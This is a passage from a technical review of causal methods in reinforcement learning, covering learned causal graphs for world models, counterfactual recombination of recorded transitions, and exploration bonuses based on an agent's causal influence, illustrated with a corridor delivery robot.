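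A prediction test finds causes only under further assumptions. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral project by CDL's first author, explains that an input can help prediction without being a direct cause, as a weather forecast predicts rain without producing it. CDL assumes that the state includes every relevant variable, that variables don't affect one another within a time step, that chance affects each variable independently, and that no two influences cancel exactly. It also assumes that the variables contain no redundant information. If the robot recorded its position twice, as "at the door" and as "not at the shelf", neither entry would improve the prediction once the other was known, and the test would delete both arrows to the lock.

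The data must also cover the state space widely, so CDL trains a separate policy to collect it. This policy earns a reward wherever the prediction from all inputs is more accurate than the prediction from the current graph, since a gap suggests a missing arrow.

Once CDL has a graph, it keeps the variables that the action can affect, directly or through others, and any variables that influence those. In the corridor it would keep the robot's position, the key, the lock, the parcel and the delivery, and discard the other five, which reduces 1,024 states to 32. If a low battery weakened the robot's grip, CDL would keep the battery too. For each new task, it learns to predict the reward from the remaining variables and plans by simulating many sequences of actions in its world model.

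### How well CDL worked

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulations. One has ten objects whose colours change in chain reactions, and the other has a robot arm at a table with three cubes and three irrelevant moving markers. CDL correctly classified between 99.1% and 100% of possible arrows in the three versions of the colour simulation, and 90.2% in the robot simulation.

The second figure sounds better than it is, because most of the table problem's 552 possible arrows are absent and a graph with no arrows would have scored about 75%. CDL found only 61% of the true arrows, though 98% of the arrows it reported were true. Together these figures imply that about 135 arrows exist, and that CDL found about 83, missed 52 and added about two false ones. Most of the missed arrows concerned cubes that can block the arm, which happened rarely in the data. Wang and colleagues also produced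 these scores with a threshold they chose after training by comparing the results with the true graph, which would not be available in a real problem.

CDL's main advantage appeared in out-of-distribution tests. Wang and colleagues compared it with dense models, which predict every variable from all the others. One was a graph neural network, which passes information between all pairs of objects. All the models predicted familiar states about equally well. The researchers then moved objects or markers to unseen positions and measured accuracy only on variables that do not depend on those positions. The dense models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments, while CDL's hardly changed. In one version of the colour problem, CDL scored 97.3% on both familiar and unseen states, while an earlier sparse model that allows each variable only one cause fell from 88.0% to 35.7%.

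Some of these shifts were extreme. In the main colour test, the unseen positions had a standard deviation of 1,000, compared with about 0.01 in training. When the standard deviation was 100, the graph network still did about as well as CDL in the simplest version of the test. But in the table task, the graph network's predictions became much worse after a far milder shift of the markers, so the advantage of a sparse graph does not depend on extreme inputs.

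The arm learned to lift and stack a cube in fewer episodes with CDL than with any of the other models. The gain was less clear on the simpler tasks of reaching a position and matching colours. All four tasks give graded rewards at most steps, so none of them tests the method on sparse rewards. In another simulation, where every object can push or block every other, the true graph was dense and CDL had no advantage.

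### Finding the causes of the reward

CDL discards variables without taking the task into account, so it keeps too many for some tasks and too few for others. If the robot only had to wait at the door, CDL would still keep all five task variables. If deliveries earned a reward only in working hours, CDL would discard the working-hours variable, because the robot cannot affect it and it does not affect the robot's actions. The robot could then never learn when to deliver.

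Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrected this with Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), described in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. CBM applies the same kind of test to the reward, predicting it with and without each variable. It keeps the reward's direct causes and everything that influences them through the dynamics. For the original delivery task, it would keep the robot's position, the lock and the parcel as direct causes, and the key because it affects the lock and the parcel. For waiting at the door, it would keep only the position. In theory, the result is the smallest set of variables that preserves the value of the best policy. The graph of the dynamics stays the same for every task in an environment, so only the reward's causes have to be found again for a new task.

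CBM also predicts a variable's next value differently, using a network that scores many candidate values and picks the best instead of computing the value directly. This suits abrupt events such as a gripper touching a block, which ordinary networks tend to smooth over. In a simulation with several blocks, the change raised the graph's accuracy from 87.5% to 90.5%. For the task of picking up a block, it raised the share of variables that CBM correctly kept or discarded from 53.2% to 95.7%. A few wrong arrows can make many of these decisions wrong, because one false arrow into a relevant variable brings in another variable and all of its causes.

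CBM learned at least as efficiently as CDL and two other abstraction methods on all five tasks. On three of them it came close to an oracle that was given the right variables from the start. In the hardest task, an arm has to pull a distant block closer with a tool and then put it in a box. An agent given the full state had learned only to grasp the tool after 40,000 episodes, while CBM got much further. When Wang and colleagues replaced the irrelevant variables with random noise in two block tasks, only the success rates of CBM and the oracle stayed roughly the same.

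The experimenters added forty irrelevant variables to every environment, and twenty of these variables followed the robot's actions. A method that discards irrelevant variables is bound to look good under these conditions. How much the method helps elsewhere depends on how many irrelevant variables and missing arrows ordinary problems contain.

### Sparse world models

A simpler way to find a graph is to train a world model that can use any input but is penalized for each one it uses. CDL's experiments included such a model. In the table task, it found 46% of the true arrows, and 84% of the arrows it reported were true, both worse than CDL's results. The penalty is hard to set. If it is high, the model drops inputs that matter only in rare events, such as collisions, because they contribute little to average accuracy, and if it is low, the model keeps inputs whose coincidental correlations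 slightly improve predictions of frequent events.

The approach also assumes that most arrows are absent. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked this in eight standard simulated robot tasks. They computed how each variable at the next step responds to a tiny change in each current variable, and counted the pairs that never showed a response. Four tasks had no such pairs. In the other four, 5% to 19% of pairs never showed a response, and these figures are upper limits because the data covered only part of the state space.

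Two of the eight tasks involve running, one with a simulated cheetah and the other with a two-legged walker. In both, only 5% of the possible arrows between state variables were absent. CBM's experiments also used a cheetah and a walker, but with the forty irrelevant variables added, so much of the sparsity CBM exploited there probably came from those variables rather than the robots.

Pandaram and colleagues found that many influences are present only some of the time. In a task where a robotic finger turns an object, some variables had no effect on others in 85% of steps, and the connection appeared mainly on contact. A single graph for all states must include an arrow for this connection even when it is inactive, which is why some methods use a separate graph for each state. A plain sparsity penalty did not recover this pattern. It made the network sparser but its predictions worse, and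 even networks trained on the true responses remained far less sparse than the real dynamics.

Another way to handle uncertain arrows is to keep several graphs, as Murillo-González and colleagues do in a model called CADY. They first train a network that uses all inputs. They then raise the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and add up how strongly each output responds to each input. They convert the totals to probabilities between 2% and 98%, so no arrow is ever certain or impossible. For each prediction during planning, CADY draws a new graph from these probabilities and hides the inputs that the graph leaves out. C-PSRL instead keeps the same graph for an entire episode.

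In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, CADY's probabilities matched the true graph except for one arrow, from the pole's rotation to the cart's speed, whose probability was too low. A method that commits to one graph might have deleted that arrow permanently, but CADY still uses it some of the time. Replacing the probabilities with a fixed graph reduced performance by 3.2% in this task and by 5.8% in one where a robot arm pushed an object. These differences are modest and come from ten repetitions. CADY's probabilities also describe which inputs its first network uses, so an arrow that reflects only a coincidence in the training data can receive a high probability.

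### Graphs from language models

A language model can propose arrows in the causal graph before the agent takes its first step. *PillagerBench* (2025), a test in which teams of language-model agents compete in the video game Minecraft, includes an agent that does this. Its language model uses a description of the game to list the items that each action requires and produces. After every episode, the model reads a record of what happened and adds new relations to the list.

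For the corridor robot, a sentence about a locked door would probably be enough for a language model to draw the arrow from the key to the lock. This avoids the attempts that a statistical test would need, and it works even if the robot rarely reaches the door. But the description would not mention a wiring fault that jams the lock whenever the radio plays. A language model cannot reliably infer facts specific to one building, so the agent still has to check the proposed arrows against experience. The method also needs named variables, which a camera does not provide.

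### When nobody supplies the variables

CDL and CBM both start from a list of variables, and both papers leave images to future work. Most attempts to extract variables from images divide each picture into a fixed number of "slots", ideally one per object. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, represent each image as a set of object descriptions and add one description for the action and one for the reward. Their world model, STICA, predicts how these descriptions change and interact. They report that it learned faster and reached better final results than leading agents in environments with many objects.

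Wang uses independent movement as the clue. He starts with a latent action model, which learns from videos without recorded actions. One network compares successive frames and summarises what changed in a short code, the latent action. Another predicts the next frame from the earlier ones and this code. The code must be short, or it could simply contain the next frame. But a single short code cannot describe many things moving at once, so Wang's factored latent action model (FLAM) divides the scene into several factors and gives each its own code.

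FLAM predicted videos of grid worlds, computer games and road traffic more accurately than a model with a single code. An experimenter could also change the movements of one figure without affecting the others. But when a green and a red figure always made the same moves and the model had few factors available, it merged them into one factor. A corridor robot that learned from videos in which the key and the parcel always travel together might also treat them as one object. It would then have no variable for the key alone, so no later test could find an arrow from the key to the lock.

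### A missing arrow and a superfluous one

Suppose the robot already holds the key and the parcel, and has tried *unlock* 100 times, 40 times at the door and 60 times at the shelf. The lock turned 24 times, always at the door. A model with the arrow from position to lock estimates a success rate of 60% at the door and 0% at the shelf. Without that arrow, the model estimates 24% in both places. That estimate depends on where the robot made its attempts as well as on the lock. If 90 of the 100 tries had been at the door, it would have been about 54%.

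The faulty model gives the shelf and the door the same estimated success rate, so the planner may choose the shelf. After 1,000 more failures there, the estimate for both places falls to 24 out of 1,100, or about 2%, so the planner still has no reason to move the robot.

Some missing arrows do little damage. Without the arrow from the key to the lock, the model would also misjudge how often unlocking works. But the robot would still fetch the key, because it cannot pick up the parcel without the key.

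An unnecessary arrow from the radio to the lock makes the robot keep separate success rates for when the radio is on and off. If the radio plays a tenth of the time, the robot needs about 240 tries at the door, instead of 24, to estimate the success rate for when the radio is on to a standard error of 10 percentage points. Until then, three tries with the radio on will all fail by chance about 6% of the time, and the robot may then wait until the radio is off before it tries the door.

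More data solves the problem only if the data include both cases. If the radio never played during training, the robot has no estimate for that case, and a neural network will make an arbitrary guess. Dense models have every unnecessary arrow, which explains why their predictions got worse at unseen positions in CDL's tests. One of the three CDL runs at the table had a false arrow from a marker, and its predictions also got slightly worse when the markers moved to unseen positions.

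### Experiments with wrong graphs

Experiments on simpler causal problems agree with this account. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) compared methods for choosing interventions when their five-variable graph was wrong. All of them did worse as more arrows were missing or reversed, and the paper describes the resulting errors as irreversible. Extra arrows did relatively mild damage. *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022) likewise found that a few extra arrows increased regret only slightly. The likely reason, according to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), is that a network learns to give a useless input almost no weight if the agent intervenes on it often enough.

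Extra arrows in the graph can still make a decision impossible. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) calculates the range of effects an action could have when a hidden confounder prevents an exact answer. With the correct graph, the range was 0.01 to 0.41 at its widest, so the action increased the outcome. Adding two extra arrows widened the range to −0.35 to 0.67. This range still contained the correct one, but it no longer showed whether the action increased or decreased the outcome.

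An arrow pointing the wrong way does more harm than one marked as unknown. *Use What You Know* (2026) trained a model that estimates causal effects and also accepts a partial graph as input. Its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers reversed some of the arrows in that graph, but only gradually when they marked the same arrows as unknown. An engineer who is unsure about an arrow should therefore mark it as unknown rather than guess. In a graph that runs from one time step to the next, a reversed arrow would point into the past. The nearest equivalent error is to omit the correct arrow from the key to the lock and add a false one from the lock to the key.

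These results suggest that a learner should include doubtful arrows and remove them later. CDL does the opposite at the table, where it misses about 52 true arrows and adds about two false ones. With a lower threshold, CDL would find more of the true arrows but also add more false ones based on coincidence, which would weaken its main strength, out-of-distribution performance. The right balance depends on whether the agent will work in familiar conditions or new ones.

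### Counting the data spent on the graph

Many of the learning curves in this literature leave out the data used to find the graph. CDL's curves begin after the world model is complete and show only the further episodes for each task. The paper gives two different figures for the data behind the table model, 1.8 million and 28.8 million transitions. Three tasks share this model, so even by the lower figure, each would have to take 600,000 fewer steps than it would without a world model to offset the data used to build it. The dense models were trained on the same transitions, so the comparison with them is fair. It shows that a sparse world model is better than a dense one, but not whether building either saves steps overall.

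For picking up and stacking blocks, CBM used a world model already trained on two million transitions, which its learning curves omit. For the tool task, the cheetah and the walker, it learned the graph and the policy together, so the curves include all the data it used. CBM still came close to the oracle on the cheetah and the walker, and clearly beat learning from the full state on the tool task. Learning a graph can therefore save more data than it uses within a single task, at least when the state contains forty useless variables. GRADER and CADY also find their graphs in the data that train their world models, so they need no separate experiment.

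None of these counts includes human work. People chose the variables in CDL and CBM, and CDL's tabletop data collection relied on ready-made skills such as grasping, lifting and pushing. CBM's search for the causes of the reward used a numerical reward that the simulator supplied at every step. Its experiments do not show how many judgements a person would have to provide for the same search.

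## Making extra training data by recombining past experience

CDL and CBM use causal structure to build better world models, but an agent can also use it to make new training data from transitions it has already recorded. If two objects did not affect each other at some moment, the record of one remains valid whatever the other was doing, so the agent can combine that record with one of the other object from a different moment.

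### Two arms that rarely touch

If a robot's two arms share a table, they can collide, so a single causal graph for all states needs arrows from each arm to the other, even if they rarely touch. Pitis, Creager and Garg argue in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) that such global graphs are usually too dense to be of much use.

They instead propose local causal models, which cover only a chosen set of states and actions. A local model keeps an arrow between two variables only if one can influence the other somewhere in that set. When the arms are far apart, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, one for each arm and its action.

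### How CoDA swaps parts

Pitis and colleagues' algorithm, counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA), combines two recorded transitions. In one, for example, the left arm might lift a cup while the right arm rests, and in the other the right arm might open a drawer while the left arm rests.

1. CoDA computes a mask for each transition, a table of zeros and ones that marks which variables and actions influence which next values at that moment.
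2. It uses the masks to divide each transition into independent parts, which are groups of variables with no arrows between them.
3. It picks a part that both transitions have, such as the right arm, and copies that part's state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
4. It computes a new mask for the combined state and action.
5. It keeps the new transition if the copied part is still independent, and otherwise discards it.

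The robot now has an example of lifting the cup while opening the drawer, although it has never done both at once. Both halves of the next state come from real records, so CoDA does not need a model that predicts them accurately.

The new mask matters when both arms reach for the middle of the table. Each arm may have done this safely while the other was out of the way, but together they would collide, and neither record includes the result of that collision.

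This check does not catch every invalid combination. Pitis and colleagues describe two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor never changes within a room, so each room's mask shows no influence of the floor on movement. Swapping the floors would produce a transition in which the robot walks on ice as if the floor were dry. CoDA is valid only if the same equations govern each part in both original transitions and in the combination.

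### More combinations from the same observations

If $n$ transitions all split into the same $m$ independent parts, CoDA can take each part from any of the $n$ transitions, which gives up to $n^m$ combinations. For example, 100 transitions of two separate arms yield up to 10,000 combinations, and a third independent object would raise the limit to a million.

The 10,000 combinations all reuse the same 100 real transitions, so they are not independent observations. If the left arm dropped the cup in 30 of the real transitions, it will drop the cup in about 3,000 of the combinations. Treating those as separate trials would give the 30% estimate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, but the true standard error is still 4.6 points because the arm made only 100 attempts.

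The combinations help because most neural networks take the whole state as one input. A network trained only on examples where the left arm lifts the cup while the right arm rests may learn that success depends on the right arm resting. In the combined data, the left arm succeeds at the same rate whatever the right arm does.

An agent with a good factored model of the dynamics can also benefit from recombined data. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) point out in *MoCoDA* that pool balls far apart do not affect one another now but will probably collide later. The best shot therefore depends on the positions of all the balls, and an agent has to learn the value of many combinations of positions even if it can predict each ball separately.

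### Early results

The 2020 paper's clearest test is a version of the video game Pong with three parts, the ball and two paddles. The researchers recorded up to 250,000 transitions from a trained player with added noise, then trained new agents on these records alone. They compared CoDA with ordinary training and with MBPO, which generates extra transitions from a learned world model. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs. For CoDA, it shows the results for the best of several ratios of real to recombined data.

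| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA, best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

Ordinary training needed about 75,000 transitions to match the result CoDA achieved with 25,000. Pitis and colleagues summarise the overall benefit more cautiously, as roughly equal to doubling the real data. CoDA learned its masks from the same recordings, so in this test learning them required no extra steps.

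In a second environment, an agent had to move up to four bouncing balls to fixed positions. CoDA enlarged the agent's stored experience about eightfold, and the agent learned faster than without the extra data. Masks taken from the simulator worked best. Masks from a network first trained on about 42,000 random steps helped less. When the researchers used the same network to predict whole transitions, the agent did poorly. This supports the idea that it is easier to learn which objects interact than to predict exactly what they will do. But each result comes from only three training runs.

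CoDA also roughly doubled sample efficiency in two tasks with a simulated robot arm, over five runs each. In one, FetchPush, the arm pushes a block to a target, and in the other it slides two pucks. Here the researchers wrote the mask by hand, treating objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart.

### When the mask is wrong

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, tested CoDA with learned masks in place of that handwritten rule, on a two-block version of the pushing task. Over thirty runs, it did worse than training without any extra data. CoDA took its masks from attention weights, which indicate how much a network uses each object to predict another. In these tasks the weights failed to recover the true influences, and the swaps produced physically impossible transitions.

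Armengol Urpí and colleagues' own method, CAIAC, uses a simpler estimate of how much the choice of action in each state changes each object's next state. It swaps only the objects that the action hardly affects, and assumes that objects rarely influence each other. It also omits the second mask, because its influence estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar combinations, and accepts a few impossible transitions instead.

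In a simulated kitchen, human operators had demonstrated tasks in only a few fixed orders, so the light, for example, was only ever on when the microwave was open. The researchers started the agent from new combinations of object states. With CAIAC, it moved the kettle in 81% of attempts, compared with 18% for CoDA and 7% without extra data. For the microwave, the figures were 75%, 7% and 1%. But CAIAC reached only 14% on the sliding cabinet and almost never managed the light switch or the hinged cabinet, probably because the recordings lacked suitable arm movements, which swapping objects cannot supply.

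CAIAC's advantage also depended on how scarce the data were. In the two-block pushing task, CAIAC clearly helped when the agent had 20% of the 20,000 recorded episodes, but made no difference when the agent had all of them.

All these methods start from a state that already lists the objects separately. If a video model has merged a key and a parcel into one variable, no mask can separate them.

### A changed mixture of experience

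Recombination also changes how often the agent sees different situations. CoDA creates new transitions only from moments when some parts do not interact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 real transitions involve contact between the arms. If CoDA adds 3,000 transitions without contact, the share with contact falls from 10% to 2.5%, although contact may be what the agent finds difficult. In Pong, training with five recombined transitions for each real one gave slightly worse results than training with three. Pitis and colleagues attribute the difference to this kind of shift.

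MoCoDA gives the designer more control over the mixture. It generates combined states and actions in which the inputs to each causal mechanism resemble those in past data, then predicts the next state with a learned model that follows the mask. Because it uses a model, it also works when two mechanisms share an input, whereas CoDA needs completely separate parts.

In one test, a robot had to use a hook to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table, but its recordings only showed it sweeping one box and leaving the other in the centre. Over three runs, an agent trained on the recordings succeeded 0.7% of the time. MoCoDA raised this to 38.7%. Independent recombination rarely puts both boxes at the side (only 1% of the time if each is there in a tenth of the recordings), so Pitis and colleagues also rebalanced the data to cover all pairs of box positions evenly, which raised the success rate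 to 84.0%. With a model that ignored the causal structure, the success rate on rebalanced data was only 26.0%.

The experiment shows that the right structure can help, but the researchers supplied much of that structure themselves. They assumed access to the mask and used their knowledge that box positions mattered for the task. In a simpler navigation test, the original CoDA did almost as well as MoCoDA.

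### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Other methods keep the chance events of a past episode but change the actions, as in the earlier question of whether yesterday's robot would have delivered the parcel. da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain that this is useful because the real and replayed episodes share the same chance events, so any difference in their returns comes from the changed actions.

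Replay can also correct for wrong probabilities in a model. Suppose the corridor robot's model puts the lock's success rate at 90% when it is really 60%. In episodes simulated from scratch, the right sequence of actions would succeed 90% of the time. If the robot instead replays 100 episodes whose records show whether the lock was free, the sequence will succeed in about 60 of them. With a perfect model, both methods would give the same success rate on average.

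In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), Buesing, Weber and colleagues tested this idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. In their version, noise hid each tile 90% of the time. An ordinary world model had to generate new puzzles for practice, many of them impossible to solve. The counterfactual method, CF-GPS, inferred the actual puzzle from the full record of a 50-step episode and simulated ten new attempts at it. It learned a better policy than the model-based alternatives.

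CF-GPS also beat an agent without a model that had the same amount of experience, but this is weak evidence of sample efficiency because Buesing and colleagues gave CF-GPS the true rules of movement and reward, let it see the hidden puzzles while it learned to infer them, and used an expert policy to help generate the new attempts. They acknowledge that poor inference could lead CF-GPS to attribute the environment's bad luck to the agent.

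Another method, CTRL, learns the equations as well. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) apply it to single transitions in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*. One network infers the noise from the observed next state, and another combines this noise with a different action. Many sets of equations can fit the same data, but the paper proves that they all give the same counterfactual if the outcome always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. For example, if a patient's blood pressure was at the 90th percentile for the treatment given, the counterfactual is the 90th percentile for the other treatment.

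CTRL balanced a pole on a cart better than six model-based or offline alternatives when given 50 to 250 recordings of 20 steps each, especially with the fewest recordings. The evidence from medicine is much weaker. Using records of 15,656 patients with sepsis, Lu and colleagues report that their policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, and conclude that it could increase survival. No patient received the treatments it recommended, so the result depends on the learned value estimates. In addition, the percentile argument applies only to outcomes that can be ranked on a single scale, and each patient's state had 46 variables.

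*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) does not require the true equations. Its counterfactual world model edits an observed episode to show what would have happened under other actions. The agent compares the return of each version with the average of the others and makes the better actions more likely. Kim and colleagues prove that any structural causal model that fits the transition probabilities gives the correct update on average, provided its counterfactuals are exact. The choice of model affects only how much the updates vary.

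Kim and colleagues tested the method on Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under randomly placed obstacles. An ordinary world model has to generate the obstacles itself, while the counterfactual model can copy them from the recording. Over fifteen runs, agents hit 3.8% of obstacles with the counterfactual model and 7.9% with the ordinary one. The ordinary model's rate varied by 14 percentage points between runs, so one failed run could account for most of the gap. Their theory predicts a benefit when luck affects all actions alike. The corridor robot would gain less, since the sticking lock matters only if the robot chooses *unlock*.

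### Changing the goal afterwards

Hindsight experience replay (HER), a widely used method from 2017, changes the goal of a recorded episode. If a robot is meant to push a block left but pushes it right, HER stores the episode again as a successful attempt to push it right. This gives the agent useful rewards before it has achieved any of its intended goals.

Pitis and colleagues show that HER is a special case of CoDA. The goal influences which action the robot chooses, but not where the block moves once the robot has acted. The goal and the physical transition are therefore independent parts, and HER swaps the goal.

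Choosing the new goal from what happened later can reintroduce a bias. Suppose the corridor robot tries the lock in 100 episodes and succeeds in 60. HER relabels each episode with the door's final state, so the successes get the goal "unlocked" and the failures get "locked". The lock then turns in every episode with the goal "unlocked", although it actually turns only 60% of the time.

HER also produces many useless successes. If a robot never touches a block, HER treats the episode as a success at keeping the block where it is. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, filter these out by testing whether an object would have moved differently if another object had been absent. Their method, HInt, keeps episodes in which the robot's actions influence the target object through such interactions. It improved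 sample efficiency by up to four times in simulated tasks such as pushing blocks and air hockey. Checking only for movement would not work in air hockey, because the puck often moves without the robot's help. The main version of HInt must learn this test from recordings in which some objects are missing.

### New transitions need new rewards

A recombined transition has no recorded reward. If the task is to hold a cup over an open drawer, a transition with only the cup raised and another with only the drawer open both have a reward of 0, but the correct reward for their combination may be 1. In the bouncing-ball task, CoDA used the simulator's true reward function to label the new transitions. In Pong, it learned a reward function from recordings that included a numerical reward for every transition. MoCoDA likewise applies the reward function of its target task, and HER uses a rule that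 checks whether the robot reached the goal.

These methods therefore reduce the need for environment steps, but not necessarily for human feedback. If a person had rated every Pong transition, needing fewer transitions would also have meant fewer ratings. But a reward model trained on comparisons still needs as many comparisons, and it may have to be more accurate because it must score combinations that nobody has judged. If it has learned to reward the corridor light instead of a considerate delivery, it will repeat that error across thousands of new examples.

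The old feedback remains usable in two cases. First, if the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for each object, and the agent sees each of these rewards, they can move with the objects. Second, if a person does not care about the radio, their judgement of a recording stays valid when the radio is changed. Counterfactual text pairs for training reward models rely on the same idea. But CoDA's mask only shows what the radio influences in the environment, so determining whether it also influences the person's judgement requires separate knowledge of their preferences.

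## Exploring when rewards are rare: causal influence and subgoals

Recombining old experience cannot help an agent that has never done anything useful. If the corridor robot has never picked up the key, no combination of its records contains a delivery. The robot has to reach the reward at least once, and untrained agents usually look for it by acting at random.

If a task needs a particular sequence of $k$ actions, with four to choose from at each step, the first success takes $4^k$ random attempts on average.

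| Actions in the sequence | Average number of random attempts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion |

At ten attempts a second, the 20-action task would take about 3,500 years. If the agent instead received a signal after each correct action and kept the correct ones, it would need about four attempts per action, or 80 in total. Much of the research on exploration is about finding such signals that do not depend on the task's own reward.

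The table assumes that one wrong action ruins the whole attempt. But in the corridor most wrong actions do no harm, and with no time limit a robot acting at random would make its first delivery after about 38 steps on average. Random movement works less well for a robot arm, because the arm seldom touches the object it is supposed to move and spends nearly all of its early training moving through empty space.

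### Measuring what an agent can influence

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that agents should pay special attention to situations in which their actions make a difference. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'_j$ of an object $j$, given the present state $s$:

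$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s) = E_{a}\left[D_{KL}\left(P(S'_j \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(S'_j \mid s)\right)\right].$$

As in CDL's test, mutual information measures how much one variable helps to predict another. The right-hand side calculates this by using $D_{KL}$ to measure how much the forecast for each action differs from the average forecast over all actions, then averaging these differences over actions drawn uniformly at random.

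Suppose an arm has two equally likely actions, *push* and *withdraw*, and there is a cube on a table. When the cube is out of reach, it stays where it is whatever the arm does. The forecast for each action equals the average forecast, so the influence is zero. When the cube is within reach, *push* always moves it and *withdraw* never does. The cube has a 50% chance of moving if the action is unknown, but the outcome is certain once the action is known. The forecast for each action differs from the average by log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the influence is one bit.

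Influence is lower when an action's outcome depends partly on chance. When the corridor robot is at the locked door with the key, the lock turns 60% of the time after *unlock* and never after the other three actions, which averages to 15% across the four actions. The robot's influence on the lock is then 0.37 bits, compared with zero when it doesn't have the key.

The measure scores a situation, not a particular action. An arm next to the cube gets the same score whether it pushes or withdraws, because a push would move the cube. Global dynamics graphs such as CDL's average over all the data and can miss influences that are rarely active. Causal action influence avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for every state, so a brief contact counts in full whenever it is possible.

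To estimate causal influence, Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network that predicts an object's next position from the state and action, and how uncertain that prediction is. In each state they draw 64 random actions and compare the prediction for each with the average of all 64. They tested how well this measure identifies states in which a simulated arm could move an object, using how far the arm can travel in one step to decide which states counted. Its average precision was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The simulator's contact signal scored 0.77, since it misses moments when the arm could touch the object but does not. Attention weights, which CoDA used for its masks, scored 0.44.

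### An exploration bonus, a choice of actions and a replay rule

Seitzer and colleagues use the measure in three ways. The simplest is an exploration bonus, which adds $\lambda C^j(s)$ to the task reward in each state, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. In a simulated task where an arm has to pick up an object and carry it to a target, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster with the bonus than without it. Even with no task reward, it learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air.

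A bonus draws the agent back to states it has already visited, but the measure can also help it choose what to try next. The agent picks whichever of the 64 sampled actions has a predicted result that differs most from the average. Near a cube, that action will often be a push. In these experiments, 30% of the agent's actions were exploratory, and choosing them this way rather than at random roughly doubled sample efficiency. Adding the bonus improved efficiency further.

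The last use is choosing which stored experience to learn from. The method ranks past episodes by the total influence the agent had in them and replays each with probability inversely proportional to its rank, so the top episode is replayed twice as often as the second. It reached 60% success with 1.5 to 2.5 times less experience than a standard scheme that favours transitions the agent predicted badly. It also did at least as well as a scheme that used the simulator's physics to measure how much energy the arm had passed to the object, including in a task where a rotating table moved the object without the robot's help.

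With all three uses together, the agent solved the pick-and-place task 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes. The results come from ten training runs per method. The comparison agent already used hindsight experience replay, so the improvement is in addition to what relabelled goals provide.

The researchers told the agent which object mattered by measuring influence only on that object's coordinates. They also helped it by providing a state that listed the objects separately and included all relevant information.

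### Why influence is not the same as usefulness

A bonus for influence can reward the robot for staying in a state it should leave. Suppose the corridor robot stands at the locked door with the key and the parcel, and earns a bonus for its influence on the lock. Once the door is open, no action can change the lock, so the bonus stops. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, waiting forever is worth ten times the one-step bonus. Opening the door and delivering the parcel is worth more only if the bonus is below 0.1 per step, which requires $\lambda$ to be below about 0.27. If $\lambda$ is larger, the best policy is never to unlock the door. Seitzer and colleagues likewise found that too large a bonus can outweigh the task reward.

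*ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in a kitchen, where a robot has to put a meatball in a pot and cook it on a stove. An agent that maximises its influence will hold on to the pot with the meatball inside. It has no reason to put the pot on the stove, because it would then lose control of both. The influence measure also excludes the stove's effect on the meatball, since the robot's action does not directly produce it. When there are several objects, such an agent also tends to stay with the one that is easiest to move.

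Curiosity, the main alternative, rewards an agent for reaching states whose outcome it cannot yet predict. In the kitchen, a curious agent may keep rolling the meatball around the pot because the ball's path is hard to predict. If an outcome is truly random, like a coin toss, some kinds of curiosity keep rewarding the agent indefinitely.

### Rewarding new interactions

ELDEN rewards the robot for exploring where it is uncertain *whether* one thing influences another, not *how*. After a few trials, the robot has learned that the pot can move the meatball. It then gets no further reward for making the meatball roll, and can get more by finding out whether the stove affects anything.

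The method trains several neural networks to predict the next state. For each network, it calculates how strongly the prediction for one object responds to a slight change in another object's current value, and treats a response above a threshold as an active influence. The bonus is the variance of these yes-or-no results across the networks, averaged over all pairs of objects. If half of the networks show an influence of the stove on the meatball, the variance for that pair is 0.25, the maximum. If all or none do, it is zero. The bonus for each interaction therefore fades as the agent learns about it, while a bonus for influence itself lasts as long as the influence does.

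Hu and colleagues tested ELDEN on thawing food, washing a car, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and cooking with a simulated robot arm. The agents had ready-made actions such as going to an object or picking it up, and received a reward only for completing the task. Only ELDEN learned to finish the car wash, the Minecraft task and the cooking. The methods that failed included a bonus for causal action influence and two forms of curiosity. In the simpler thawing task, one of the curiosity methods learned faster than ELDEN.

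Each method had only three runs, and on the harder tasks one of ELDEN's failed to find a good policy. A badly chosen threshold could also make ELDEN fail completely. In the kitchen, it learned nothing useful unless its networks trained more often on transitions they had predicted badly, because events such as frying the meatball in butter were otherwise too rare to learn from.

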